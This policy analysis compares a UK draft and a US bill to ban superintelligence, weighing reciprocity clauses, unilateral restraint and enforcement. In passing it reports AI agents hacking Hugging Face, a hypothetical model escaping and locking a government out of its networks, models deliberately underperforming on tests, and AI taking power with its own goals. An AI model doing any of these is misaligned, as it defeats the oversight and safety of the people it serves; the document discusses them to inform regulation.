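Recklessness would matter most for ordinary AI companies. Suppose a company improves its coding assistant and finds that the model has also become much better at breaking into networks by itself. The law would presume that the work carried a substantial risk of helping to bring about superintelligence. A court would then ask whether the company had failed to consider that risk, or gone ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would have stopped.

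Its answer would depend partly on precautions the Home Secretary would have to set. Companies would need to filter their training data, avoid rewarding models for precursor skills and watch for other abilities that might carry over into those skills. Breaking these rules in a way connected to the risk would be enough to show recklessness unless the company had evidence to the contrary. The Home Secretary would also have to explain to Parliament why the precautions were adequate and went no further than necessary, and review that explanation at least every six months.

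These prohibitions would bind the government as well as companies, so a secret state project would also be illegal.

### How the UK would enforce its ban

The draft creates a two-layer compute registry. The Home Secretary would publish a register of major computing providers, starting with those that supply a large share of the country's capacity. Each provider would keep its own record of who used its computers, how much they used and, as far as it knew, what for. Any provider, whether on the register or not, would have to report a customer it suspected of breaking the law.

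Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and test AI systems. They could stop the company from watching the tests or keeping the detailed results, which would make it harder to train a model to pass next time. They could inspect a company that already had monitoring duties under the law, or one that the government had reasonable grounds to suspect of an offence.

A suspension notice could stop work for a specified period if the Home Secretary reasonably believed that someone had broken the law or was likely to, and that the work might contribute to superintelligence. A preservation notice could prevent the company from deleting evidence.

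The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction, even without any suspicion of wrongdoing, if a precursor skill in a company's AI had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security. The direction could last up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after reviewing the evidence and giving Parliament the reasons. The draft doesn't require a judge to approve any of these orders in advance.

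Under the draft, anyone who developed, deployed or operated a superintelligence could go to prison for life, as could anyone who carried out automated AI research. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. For a company with a turnover of £10 billion a year, that would be £1 billion plus up to about £1.4 million a day. A court would also confiscate the models, data and hardware involved, and the draft has no provision for compensation. Failing to take the required precautions would lead only to a fine, while defying an inspector or an emergency direction could lead to up to two years in prison.

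Individuals partly responsible for a company's crime would also be guilty unless they could show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known what was happening and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. Because these rules might tempt people to hide accidents, the Home Secretary would have six months to set up protection for whistleblowers and for developers who reported unintended results.

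The law would apply where a substantial part of the work took place in the UK. Researchers in London who designed and ran a project using chips in Norway would probably be breaking it. A company that did all its work in the United States would not be breaking it, even if it sold the finished model to British customers, but it would be if it operated a superintelligence from Britain.

The final part of the draft would require the government to seek a worldwide ban and hold at least one ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. The government would also have to work with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) and report to Parliament each year on its progress. It would have to plan for a superintelligence built abroad and rehearse those plans every six months. These duties would make it harder for ministers to pass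 the national ban and then neglect the treaty. No law can make other governments agree to a treaty, but the national ban would continue even if they refused.

### What the US bill would do

When Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September, it had no number yet, according to Roll Call. Fortune reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

The definition of superintelligence has narrowed since the first announcement. Sanders and Casar's original summary included AI that could match humans across a broad range of tasks. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill itself covers AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, so a system that only matched people would no longer qualify under this test. The other test, on disempowering humanity, now also covers destroying it.

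The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced AI", defined as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about one-fiftieth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4, and 10,000 H100 chips could perform that much computation in about 12 days. Casar said the pause would not affect all AI and that he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs.

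The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit a plan before development began and get final approval before releasing the system to the public. A board of AI experts would advise the department, which would monitor frontier systems throughout development and use.

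Like the UK draft, the US bill addresses precursors. Casar told reporters that it would ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify its own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials. Under the original summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep its model if it could remove the capability that caused concern, but a superintelligence would have to be destroyed.

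Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. In the summary's words, companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The new department would also work with the State Department on an international ban. Under the original summary, US policy would be to use export controls to prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere in the world.

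### How the two bills differ

During the US pause, it would be illegal for the company in the earlier example to train its model using 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever the model was for. After the pause, the company would need a charter and an approved plan. In the UK, it could start without permission, as long as it took the required precautions, wasn't trying to improve a precursor skill and didn't leave the research to AI. ControlAI recommends a training licence elsewhere but left it out of its own draft.

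An American company could estimate the size of a training run in advance, so it would know before it started whether the US pause applied. A British company might not learn that the UK draft covered its model until it had finished and tested it. But the UK draft could also cover a small model trained specifically to hack into computers, even if the training run was far below 10²⁵ FLOP. The US pause would not cover that model, although the rules on precursor characteristics might.

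Both bills also give politicians more control than ControlAI's original plan, which called for a politically independent regulator. The Home Secretary could hand enforcement to another public body but would remain responsible for it. In the US, the new department would be part of the cabinet.

That matters especially for the American pause, which has no fixed end date. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving the department short of staff, or end it by filling the posts quickly and issuing weak rules. Britain would have no general pause. Its closest equivalent, the emergency direction, would stop one company at a time.

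## The case for restraint that depends on other countries

ControlAI's draft of the UK bill would come into force three months after Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, regardless of what other countries were doing, and would stay in force until Parliament repealed it. A middle view is that a country should restrict itself now but write into its law what happens if others don't follow. A reciprocity clause does this by making a national restriction begin, continue or end depending on what other countries do.

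The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* cites two heads of AI companies who have said they would slow down on similar terms. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused. In February Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was in favour of trying to slow down if other countries did. Sanders used both statements to argue for a moratorium on data centres that does not depend on what others do, but they are better evidence of support for a conditional law.

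### Aguirre's conditional pause

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes that the US pause training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and warn other countries hosting AI development that it might lift the pause if they refuse to take similar steps.

The warning would give other governments a reason to act. It would also address some Americans' fear that the US would restrict itself while China raced ahead. The US would give up little at first by pausing, since no known training run has reached 10²⁷ FLOP, but for the same reason other governments might not care much if the US lifted the pause.

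Aguirre sets no deadline for other governments and doesn't say what would count as similar steps or who would judge them. The pause starts as a request from the executive branch, so a president could presumably end it by withdrawing the request. However, the safety standards in Keep the Future Human prohibit runs above the ceiling until countries agree to raise it. The two proposals are consistent only if the warning applies before a treaty and the standards apply afterwards.

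AI Futures Project would let the US tighten its limits if China adopted similar rules and relax them if China sped up. The group would start slowing American companies even without a promise from China, because it thinks the US is far enough ahead to slow down for a while and speed up again before China overtakes it. Officials would also gain experience they could use in a later treaty.

If superintelligence would be a disaster for whoever built it, as Miotti argues, then China's refusal to stop would be a poor reason to resume work on it. A reciprocity clause makes more sense for AI below that level, which could give a country a military or economic advantage. A legislature could therefore ban superintelligence unconditionally and attach the clause only to a wider pause on frontier AI.

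### What the bills say about other countries

The UK draft has no reciprocity clause. Ministers could loosen some of the precautions that companies must take, but they couldn't lift the criminal offences, even if a foreign project seemed likely to produce superintelligence.

A clause would be fairly easy to add, because the government would already have to collect much of the evidence. Under ControlAI's draft, the yearly report to Parliament would cover the amount and use of computing power worldwide, the dangerous skills of AI systems and the risks from foreign states.

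Under the US bill, domestic events determine when the pause ends. Neither Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, nor Stan mentions a condition about other countries, and neither do Sanders and Casar in their summary. On these accounts, a Chinese company could train a model a hundred times larger than Grok 4 without changing the American pause.

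Sanders has used reciprocity differently in another bill. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the US Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the US. It would also bar exports of chips and other hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed a set of reforms and expressly lifted it, regardless of what other countries did.

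This kind of clause puts pressure on other countries without threatening to build dangerous AI. But only a country that controls part of the chip supply can use it, which rules out Britain. The version in the U.S. Senate bill is also poorly targeted, because it requires foreign laws to be comparable to the reforms, which include union jobs at data centres and protection against higher electricity bills. A country could ban all frontier training and still lose access to American chips because its data centres made electricity more expensive. The export ban would also begin before Congress had passed the reforms, so the US would be demanding laws it didn't have itself.

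### A law that starts when others act

A cautious legislature could pass a ban but delay its start until named countries had adopted equivalents. A British ban, for example, might take effect on the date the Home Secretary certified that the United States and China had both passed matching bans on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. The evidence that the laws matched would be mostly public, because governments normally publish their criminal laws, but it would be harder to certify that the two countries were enforcing them.

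A law that binds a country only after other countries act places no burden on it until then. This makes the law fairly easy to pass, but it may never take effect. Under the National Popular Vote compact, US states agree to give their electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the most votes nationwide. The agreement takes effect only once its members have 270 electoral votes, enough to elect a president. Maryland joined first, in 2007, but by the end of 2024 the members had 209 votes, so the compact had never taken effect.

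By then, about 20 states had also passed laws or resolutions in favour of permanent daylight saving time, which federal law forbids. Utah's 2020 law takes effect only if Congress changes that rule and at least four other western states make the same switch. The US Senate approved the change in 2022, but the House of Representatives didn't vote on it, so people in these states went on changing their clocks.

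If a law took effect only once both the US and China had joined, either country could block it. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact avoids this problem by taking effect once its member states hold a majority of electoral votes, so no single state can block it. An AI law could take effect once it covered countries whose companies owned half the world's AI computing power. But American companies already own more than half, so the US could still block it.

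### A law that lapses unless renewed

A country could instead start its ban immediately but give it an expiry date. Before that date, a minister would report on what other countries had done, and the legislature would vote on whether to extend the ban. The legislature would decide for itself whether others had done enough and could consider evidence that would not fit a precise legal test, such as a promising round of talks.

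The emergency directions in ControlAI's draft work partly like this, since each one lapses within six months unless the Home Secretary renews it. But the draft doesn't require Parliament to vote, and renewal depends on the danger to Britain rather than on what other countries do.

A law with an expiry date ends if the legislature does nothing, which helps its opponents. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban expired in September 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. An AI company would need only to delay the renewal vote, which is usually easier than persuading a legislature to repeal a law. Renewal can also become a formality. The law that governs Britain's armed forces needs Parliament's approval every year, and Parliament gives it with little debate.

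Companies could also prepare for the expiry date by buying chips and collecting training data. AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave large amounts of computing power unused for development, and that companies might use it to advance very quickly if the agreement collapsed. It considers this less of a problem for domestic rules, partly because it doesn't expect them to last long, but with a published expiry date every company would know exactly when to be ready.

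### A power to suspend the ban

Under a suspension power, the ban has no expiry date, but the government can suspend it if a rival passes a set threshold. The legislature would first have to define that threshold, such as a training run of a certain size or a model that matches the best American one. Intelligence agencies and technical experts would look for evidence, and the president or a minister would certify that the rival had passed the threshold.

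Congress has applied a simple version of this approach to nuclear testing. A 1992 law banned American nuclear tests after 30 September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. India and Pakistan both did so in May 1998. Both governments announced their tests and instruments around the world recorded the shock waves, so nobody needed a secret report to know about them. The US didn't respond with a test of its own.

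US restraint on nuclear testing is encouraging, because it shows that a country can keep holding back after its law no longer requires it to. But only the US government could conduct American nuclear tests, and it had little need for them. With AI, several competing companies would be waiting for permission to train larger models, and at least one would probably start as soon as the law allowed it.

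A rival's AI is also harder to measure than a nuclear explosion. AI Futures Project suggests measuring American progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Auditors inside the American companies would check unreleased models, and could retrain a model to see whether it had deliberately done badly on a test. American officials could test the models that Chinese companies released but not the unreleased ones, so they might miss the moment when China passed the set point.

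A president who disliked the ban could also suspend it on weak evidence and keep that evidence secret. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring an independent body to confirm the finding, or by ending the suspension after 60 days unless legislators approved it.

### Limits that move with those of other countries

A country could also keep its ban in place but tighten or loosen the limit as others changed theirs. The European Union tried this with climate policy. In 2007 it promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, and offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

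EU governments would decide whether others had done enough. The Copenhagen climate summit of 2009 produced only voluntary pledges, and the EU kept its target at a 20% cut. Its emissions fell by about 31%, partly because of the pandemic. The offer failed to win matching cuts from other countries, but the EU kept its basic promise. A law that took effect only after others acted would not have guaranteed the 20% cut.

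Limits can also rise. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to build no battleship larger than 35,000 tons, but allowed themselves to exceed the limit if a country outside the treaty did. Two years later they asked Japan whether it was building larger ships. Japan refused to say, so they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

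AI Futures Project would adjust a limit on risk rather than size. The government would first set the limit at the lowest risk the US could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. If China regulated too, the American limit could fall further. But independent assessors would have to estimate both the danger from American companies and how much the US could slow down and still stay ahead. The group admits that the second estimate is very uncertain when a government doesn't control its rivals.

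Keep the Future Human describes a later, international stage in which a new agency would propose changes to the ceiling and member countries would agree on them. The agency could propose lowering the ceiling as better methods reduced the computing power needed for dangerous AI. Until such an agency exists, each government would have to judge its rivals itself, and could use a rival's increase to justify its own.

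### Testing a clause on three kinds of rival

To see how these designs might work together, suppose Congress added a reciprocity clause to the US bill's pause, which covers AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. In plain words, it might read:

1. The pause starts when this law takes effect.
2. Every six months, an independent technical commission reports whether anyone in China has started a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP or more since that date.
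3. If the commission has enough access to check and finds no such run, the pause continues.
4. If the commission finds such a run, American companies may train models up to that size but no larger.
5. If the commission cannot tell, the pause continues for six months while the US asks China for specific evidence. If China doesn't provide it, Congress must vote on whether to raise the limit. Unless Congress votes to raise it, the pause continues.
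6. The ban on superintelligence continues in every case.

If China complies by banning the same training runs and admitting inspectors, the pause continues, but AI could still become more dangerous. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, after two years a run just below the limit could produce a model as capable as one that took almost 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. Both countries would have to lower the limit regularly to prevent this. The clause also names only China, so a company could still train a larger model in a third country.

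Suppose China refuses, and one of its companies starts a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The American limit would rise tenfold. American companies could match the Chinese model, but they couldn't respond with a run of 10²⁷. If China rejected the pause in public but started no large run, the American limit would stay the same, because only a large run triggers the clause.

The clause would work too slowly against this rival. If the Chinese run began just after a report, American companies might have to wait almost six months before they could start their own. AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months. Congress would need to require the commission to report as soon as it found a large run, and perhaps let companies prepare their data and software in advance.

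Finally, suppose China says it has stopped but admits no inspectors. As few as 1,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months. Satellite images might show a large data centre, but not whether its chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The commission would probably have to report that it couldn't tell whether China had stopped.

In 1938 the three naval powers treated Japan's silence as a sign that it was building larger ships, and they were right. But China might keep inspectors out only to protect military or commercial secrets. If the pause ended automatically when evidence of China's compliance was missing, American companies that wanted to resume would have a reason to oppose any inspection deal. An automatic continuation would let China train in secret without a response.

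The sample clause leaves that choice to Congress, and the pause continues if legislators do nothing. Better evidence would make the choice easier. According to Roll Call, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called in September for an agreement with China on basic inspections. Without such an agreement, the commission would probably give the same answer in every report, and Congress would have to keep voting on the pause without knowing whether China had stopped.

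## The case against halting alone

Even with a reciprocity clause, some country has to restrain itself first, and many people object to that. Some want a halt or a slowdown but think it will fail unless the leading AI countries act together. Others think slowing down is a mistake in itself, and that the risk of China pulling ahead makes it a worse one.

### Why a halt might have to be joint

Scher and colleagues see little point in a US pause on its own and argue that a halt must extend to every country. They think that without worldwide enforcement, even a deal between the United States and China would hold for only a couple of years, until the next-closest developer caught up. They expect the two countries together to persuade nearly everyone else to join, with sanctions for governments that refuse.

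They admit that a joint halt would have serious drawbacks. The US would give up its lead, everyone would go without some useful AI, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse the monitoring. A country that halted alone would also lose its lead and the useful AI, but its rivals would keep creating the danger the halt was meant to prevent.

MIRI does see a possible use for a national pause. If an AI disaster convinced people that something worse was coming, the US might pause first and use its pause as leverage for a global one. The US would first need to be confident that no other country's AI was dangerous yet. MIRI thinks an international pause would probably be safer and easier to agree on. If no halt is possible yet, it wants governments to start building the "off switch", which could take years. A government that thinks the danger is small could still support this as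 a precaution.

### What AI company employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter that prompted AI Futures Project's proposals for domestic rules. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

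The signatories believe that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that society may need a way to gain time. They argue that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow all frontier AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They didn't ask anyone to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories don't want a pause.

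Competition between companies is a good argument for national law. If Anthropic slows down and OpenAI doesn't, Anthropic loses customers, but a US law could slow both at once. Competition between countries is harder to deal with because no government has authority over both the US and China.

The signatories disagree about what should come next. Among the OpenAI employees whom thezvi quotes, Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another opposes stopping at all. Jason Wolfe would start domestically by making companies reveal more about how they train models and use them internally, since voters need that information to decide on the pace of AI.

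Nate Soares of MIRI considers the letter too mild. He says some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others put it above 90%, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers gave similar estimates of its risk of collapse. He also doubts better security would help once AI systems were improving themselves. But a blunter letter would probably have attracted fewer signatures from people who build these systems, and those signatures are the main reason the letter got attention.

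### Building the brakes before using them

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, made a fuller case in March 2026 for preparation, which he calls "building the brakes". His basic argument is that safety research takes time, and if the world can't slow down, people have no plan for the case in which they need more time to survive. He strongly supports creating the option to stop, but thinks the decision to use it should depend on how dangerous AI turns out to be and how much would be lost by stopping.

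He distinguishes between two ways a country or company could slow down alone. It could "burn a lead", as AI Futures Project suggests for the US, and use its head start for safety work. Or it could drop out of the race and accept falling behind. Burning a lead gains only as much time as the lead itself, which may not be much if everyone is racing to build one. Dropping out leaves the most dangerous work to whoever stays in.

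People often describe this race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is one example. Carlsmith thinks the race could instead be a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each will hunt the stag if he trusts the other to do the same. He illustrates this with made-up risks of human extinction:

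| | **Rival holds back** | **Rival races** |
|---|---|---|
| **Your country holds back** | 10% risk; neither country dominates | 60% risk; rival dominates if people survive |
| **Your country races** | 50% risk; your country dominates if people survive | 50% risk if you finish first; your country dominates if people survive |

Whether a country should race or hold back depends on how much it minds sharing power. Suppose a government scores a world it dominates at 100, one where neither country dominates at 70, one its rival dominates at 40, and extinction at zero. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 50 on average and holding back is worth 63. If the rival races, racing is still worth 50 but holding back is worth only 16. With these scores, the government should do whatever it expects its rival to do.

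If the government scores a shared world at 50 and a world led by its rival at zero, racing scores better than holding back, by 50 to 45, even if the rival holds back. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. A government that thinks superintelligence is safe would also race, whatever its rival did.

In each of these examples, a country does worst if it holds back while its rival races. This is probably the best argument against halting alone, because it applies even to a government that badly wants a halt. However, the table describes a situation where both countries choose once, at the same time. In practice, one country can move first and see how the other responds, and Carlsmith thinks a credible sign of willingness to cooperate makes cooperation more likely.

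Carlsmith is also fairly optimistic about domestic regulation. He would make it illegal for a company to continue dangerous work until a neutral third party certified that it met clear safety standards. A national regulator could study a company's secret methods without passing them to a competitor. An international regulator would find this much harder, since American officials would assume that anything its Chinese staff learned would reach Beijing. So a country could set up its own licensing system well before anyone worked out how to run an international one.

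### What the United States could do at home

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, or IFP, a think tank, turned the employees' request into 23 recommendations. Only two of them are mainly about working with other governments. One is for the US and China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to check compliance, and the other is for national AI institutes to collaborate. The remaining 21 are domestic:

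- **Transparency (2).** Companies would publish information about how far they have automated AI research. Congress would require them to disclose how they manage the risks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish specifications for how their models should behave.
- **Government expertise (3).** Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, at least $84 million a year. The White House would clarify which agency does what, and intelligence agencies would learn more about foreign AI and counter threats to American companies.
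- **Risk guidelines (1).** The same center would write guidelines for managing very rapid improvements in AI.
- **Verification (6).** The center and industry would set up a consortium to develop ways of checking how people use AI chips. It would provide test hardware, offer prizes and arrange the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Two federal science agencies would fund research, and intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor computing power abroad without the other country's help.
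- **Resilience (2).** The government would invest in defences against cyberattacks and biological threats.
- **Keeping the US lead (7).** Officials would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, track sales of American chips, and help companies stop rivals from copying their models. They would also set security standards for model weights. Congress would ensure that companies could get enough electricity and build data centres.

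None of these measures would stop a training run. If a slowdown became necessary, IFP proposes that the government first identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. The government would then encourage any company that passed a threshold to shift staff and computing power to safety research or to serving customers, but AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

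IFP also wants policies that don't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and a ban in one country probably would. But IFP's list includes most of what an international halt would need, such as chip tracking and a tested way to inspect data centres. A supporter of the US bill could back nearly everything on the list. The main exceptions are the two recommendations on electricity and data centres, which conflict with Sanders's separate bill to stop data centre construction.

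The weakness of preparing without restraint is timing. The US might finish its verifiable data centre after the AI it was meant to control.

### Why others think restraint is a mistake

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposed the US bill on the day its sponsors announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that better AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). He considered these benefits tangible and many of the worst risks speculative. He favored continuing to build more capable AI while Congress strengthens work on safety research, testing and security.

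Castro also argued that China wouldn't stop just because the US did, so a US ban would give China an economic and military advantage without removing the danger. That objection would no longer apply if China agreed to the same ban, but his argument about lost benefits still would, so he would probably oppose a joint halt as well.

Carlsmith tries to estimate the harm done by waiting. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at roughly 0.1%. Assuming a safe superintelligence would end both, he calculates that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades. But he assumes an ideal slowdown that everyone joins. If Chinese companies kept going, a year of American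 delay might not reduce the risk by even that much.

President Trump's objection is that whoever wins superintelligence wins, as he told the United Nations. He also said that the US led China "by a lot" and would keep its lead, according to Roll Call. He rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, so he opposed international limits as well as national ones.

Like Miotti, MIRI doubts that the race is worth winning. It thinks the winning country would eventually lose power to its AI, which would probably have goals of its own.

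Trump's administration has still been willing to restrict AI at home. Besides the export controls that took two Anthropic models out of use for several weeks, officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, as Nolan reported. These emergency measures limited who could use finished models but didn't stop companies from training better ones.

The most detailed argument for staying ahead comes from Anthropic, a frontier developer. Its paper *2028* (May 2026) proposes that the US and its allies secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Anthropic fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use advanced AI for surveillance, repression and war. It wants tighter export controls, faster adoption of AI in democracies, and action against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's better model.

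Anthropic argues that an American lead would also be good for safety, because if Chinese companies were close behind, American companies would feel pressure to skip tests and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also warns that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. In US government tests using a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

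Those tests are good evidence that American companies do more to prevent misuse, but weak evidence that an American company could control a superintelligence, which is a different problem. Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants the government to hold back.

A US lead over China could still be useful to people who want a slowdown, because the US could give it up later by slowing down. But the measures that create the lead may make China less willing to cooperate. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks safety talks would go best if the US were far ahead.

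### What Anthropic and OpenAI leaders have said since

By September, Amodei had changed his emphasis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that companies must slow the pace at which they make models more capable. His first reason is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. His second is that the Hugging Face attack showed how a group of agents could go wrong. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

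Amodei says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. Today's models are good subjects for that research, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety work. Anthropic has committed to this alone, and Amodei wants governments to require it of other companies.
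2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This needs government help, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify it.

Amodei stresses that pacing doesn't mean halting training. He also still wants to hold China back, and his essay asks the US not to sell it powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry condemned the essay. This is an early sign that the second step may be hard to combine with the third.

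OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators and said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, although, like Amodei, he distinguished pacing from stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He accepted that pacing would have a downside but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American companies (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, saying in a statement that no company had solved safety well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

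In December, Amodei said he would support a pause on frontier development only if it was global and verifiable and included China, and he warned against the US delaying alone (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026). He doubted that such an agreement would last. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reported that he preferred a mix of national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation. So he accepts some restraint at home, as long as the US keeps its lead.

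### How supporters of the US bill reply

Casar replies to critics of a domestic pause that no other industry sets its own limits based on how much risk it is willing to take. This is a fair criticism of what Amodei and Altman offer instead, because their promises on evaluators are voluntary until a government makes them law, and either company could withdraw if a competitor pulled ahead.

According to Roll Call, Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them make their products even more advanced. He also urged Trump to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week, on limits that included a ban on superintelligence. Many of Sanders's critics also want the two countries to reach such an agreement.

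The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, took a position between the two. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", without explaining what that would involve. Three weeks earlier he had called for Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal, which suggests he objects more to the method than to the aim.

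### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Supporters of a national ban, supporters of conditional restraint and opponents of halting alone have different values, but they also make different predictions. The main disputes are about these questions:

- Could the country that built a superintelligence control it? Miotti and MIRI think not, while Trump's argument assumes that it could.
- Is superintelligence much more dangerous if less cautious developers build it? If the risk is about the same everywhere, one country's withdrawal does little harm. If some developers are much more reckless, it could make a catastrophe more likely.
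- How quickly is AI speeding up its own development? IFP cites a forecast that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but Epoch AI's tests showed no general acceleration as of August 2026. Amodei reported one in September. If progress is accelerating, there is less time to prepare before acting.
- How long is the US lead, and can export controls extend it? A country with a long lead can afford to pause alone for a while.
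- Would China restrain its own companies if the US went first? Castro is confident that it wouldn't, while supporters of conditional restraint would rather find out.
- Could each country tell whether the other had stopped? Carlsmith thinks large data centres are much easier to monitor than secret research into better methods. Conditional laws and joint halts both depend on the answer, while an unconditional national ban doesn't.
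- Will there be a clear warning before AI becomes uncontrollable, and enough time to act on it? Preparing now and stopping later works only if the answer to both is yes.

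## Whether a ban can be defined and enforced

People who want a ban now and people who want one that depends on China both assume that a government can define the ban clearly enough for a court to convict someone. Legislators can define it by outcome (what a system could do to humanity or the state), by capability or research aim (what it can do, or what its developers are trying to achieve), or by compute. The US bill uses all three. The UK draft uses the first two but sets no compute limit, though it requires large computing providers to keep records.

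### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Suppose a company decides in January to build a model that can do AI research by itself. It starts a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in March, finishes in June and tests the model in July. In September it puts the model to work, and in November the model escapes and locks the government out of its own computer networks.

| Basis of the offence | What the prosecutor must prove | When the proof is likely to exist |
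|---|---|---|
| Research aim | The company meant AI to do much of its research without human direction | January, if someone wrote the plan down |
| Compute | The training run exceeded the limit | March, soon after the run starts |
| Capability | The model can do something on a prohibited list | July, when the company tests it |
| Outcome | The model could defeat the state or disempower humanity | November |

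A violation of a compute limit is the simplest to prove. An investigator multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran, then checks the result against invoices and electricity bills. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the model was dangerous or that anyone meant harm. For the same reason, a compute limit would also apply to a very large model that only forecasts the weather.

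A case about capabilities depends on good tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) warns that if AI speeds up its own development, capabilities could advance faster than anyone can measure them. The company in the example might then honestly not know in July what it had built.

### Why proof of an outcome may come too late

The UK draft defines a system as superintelligent if it could defeat the army, the police and the intelligence services. Testers can find out whether a model breaks into a practice network, but nobody can safely test for that ability. The US test on disempowering humanity has the same problem. The best evidence would be a successful attack, after which the courts might no longer be able to hear a case.

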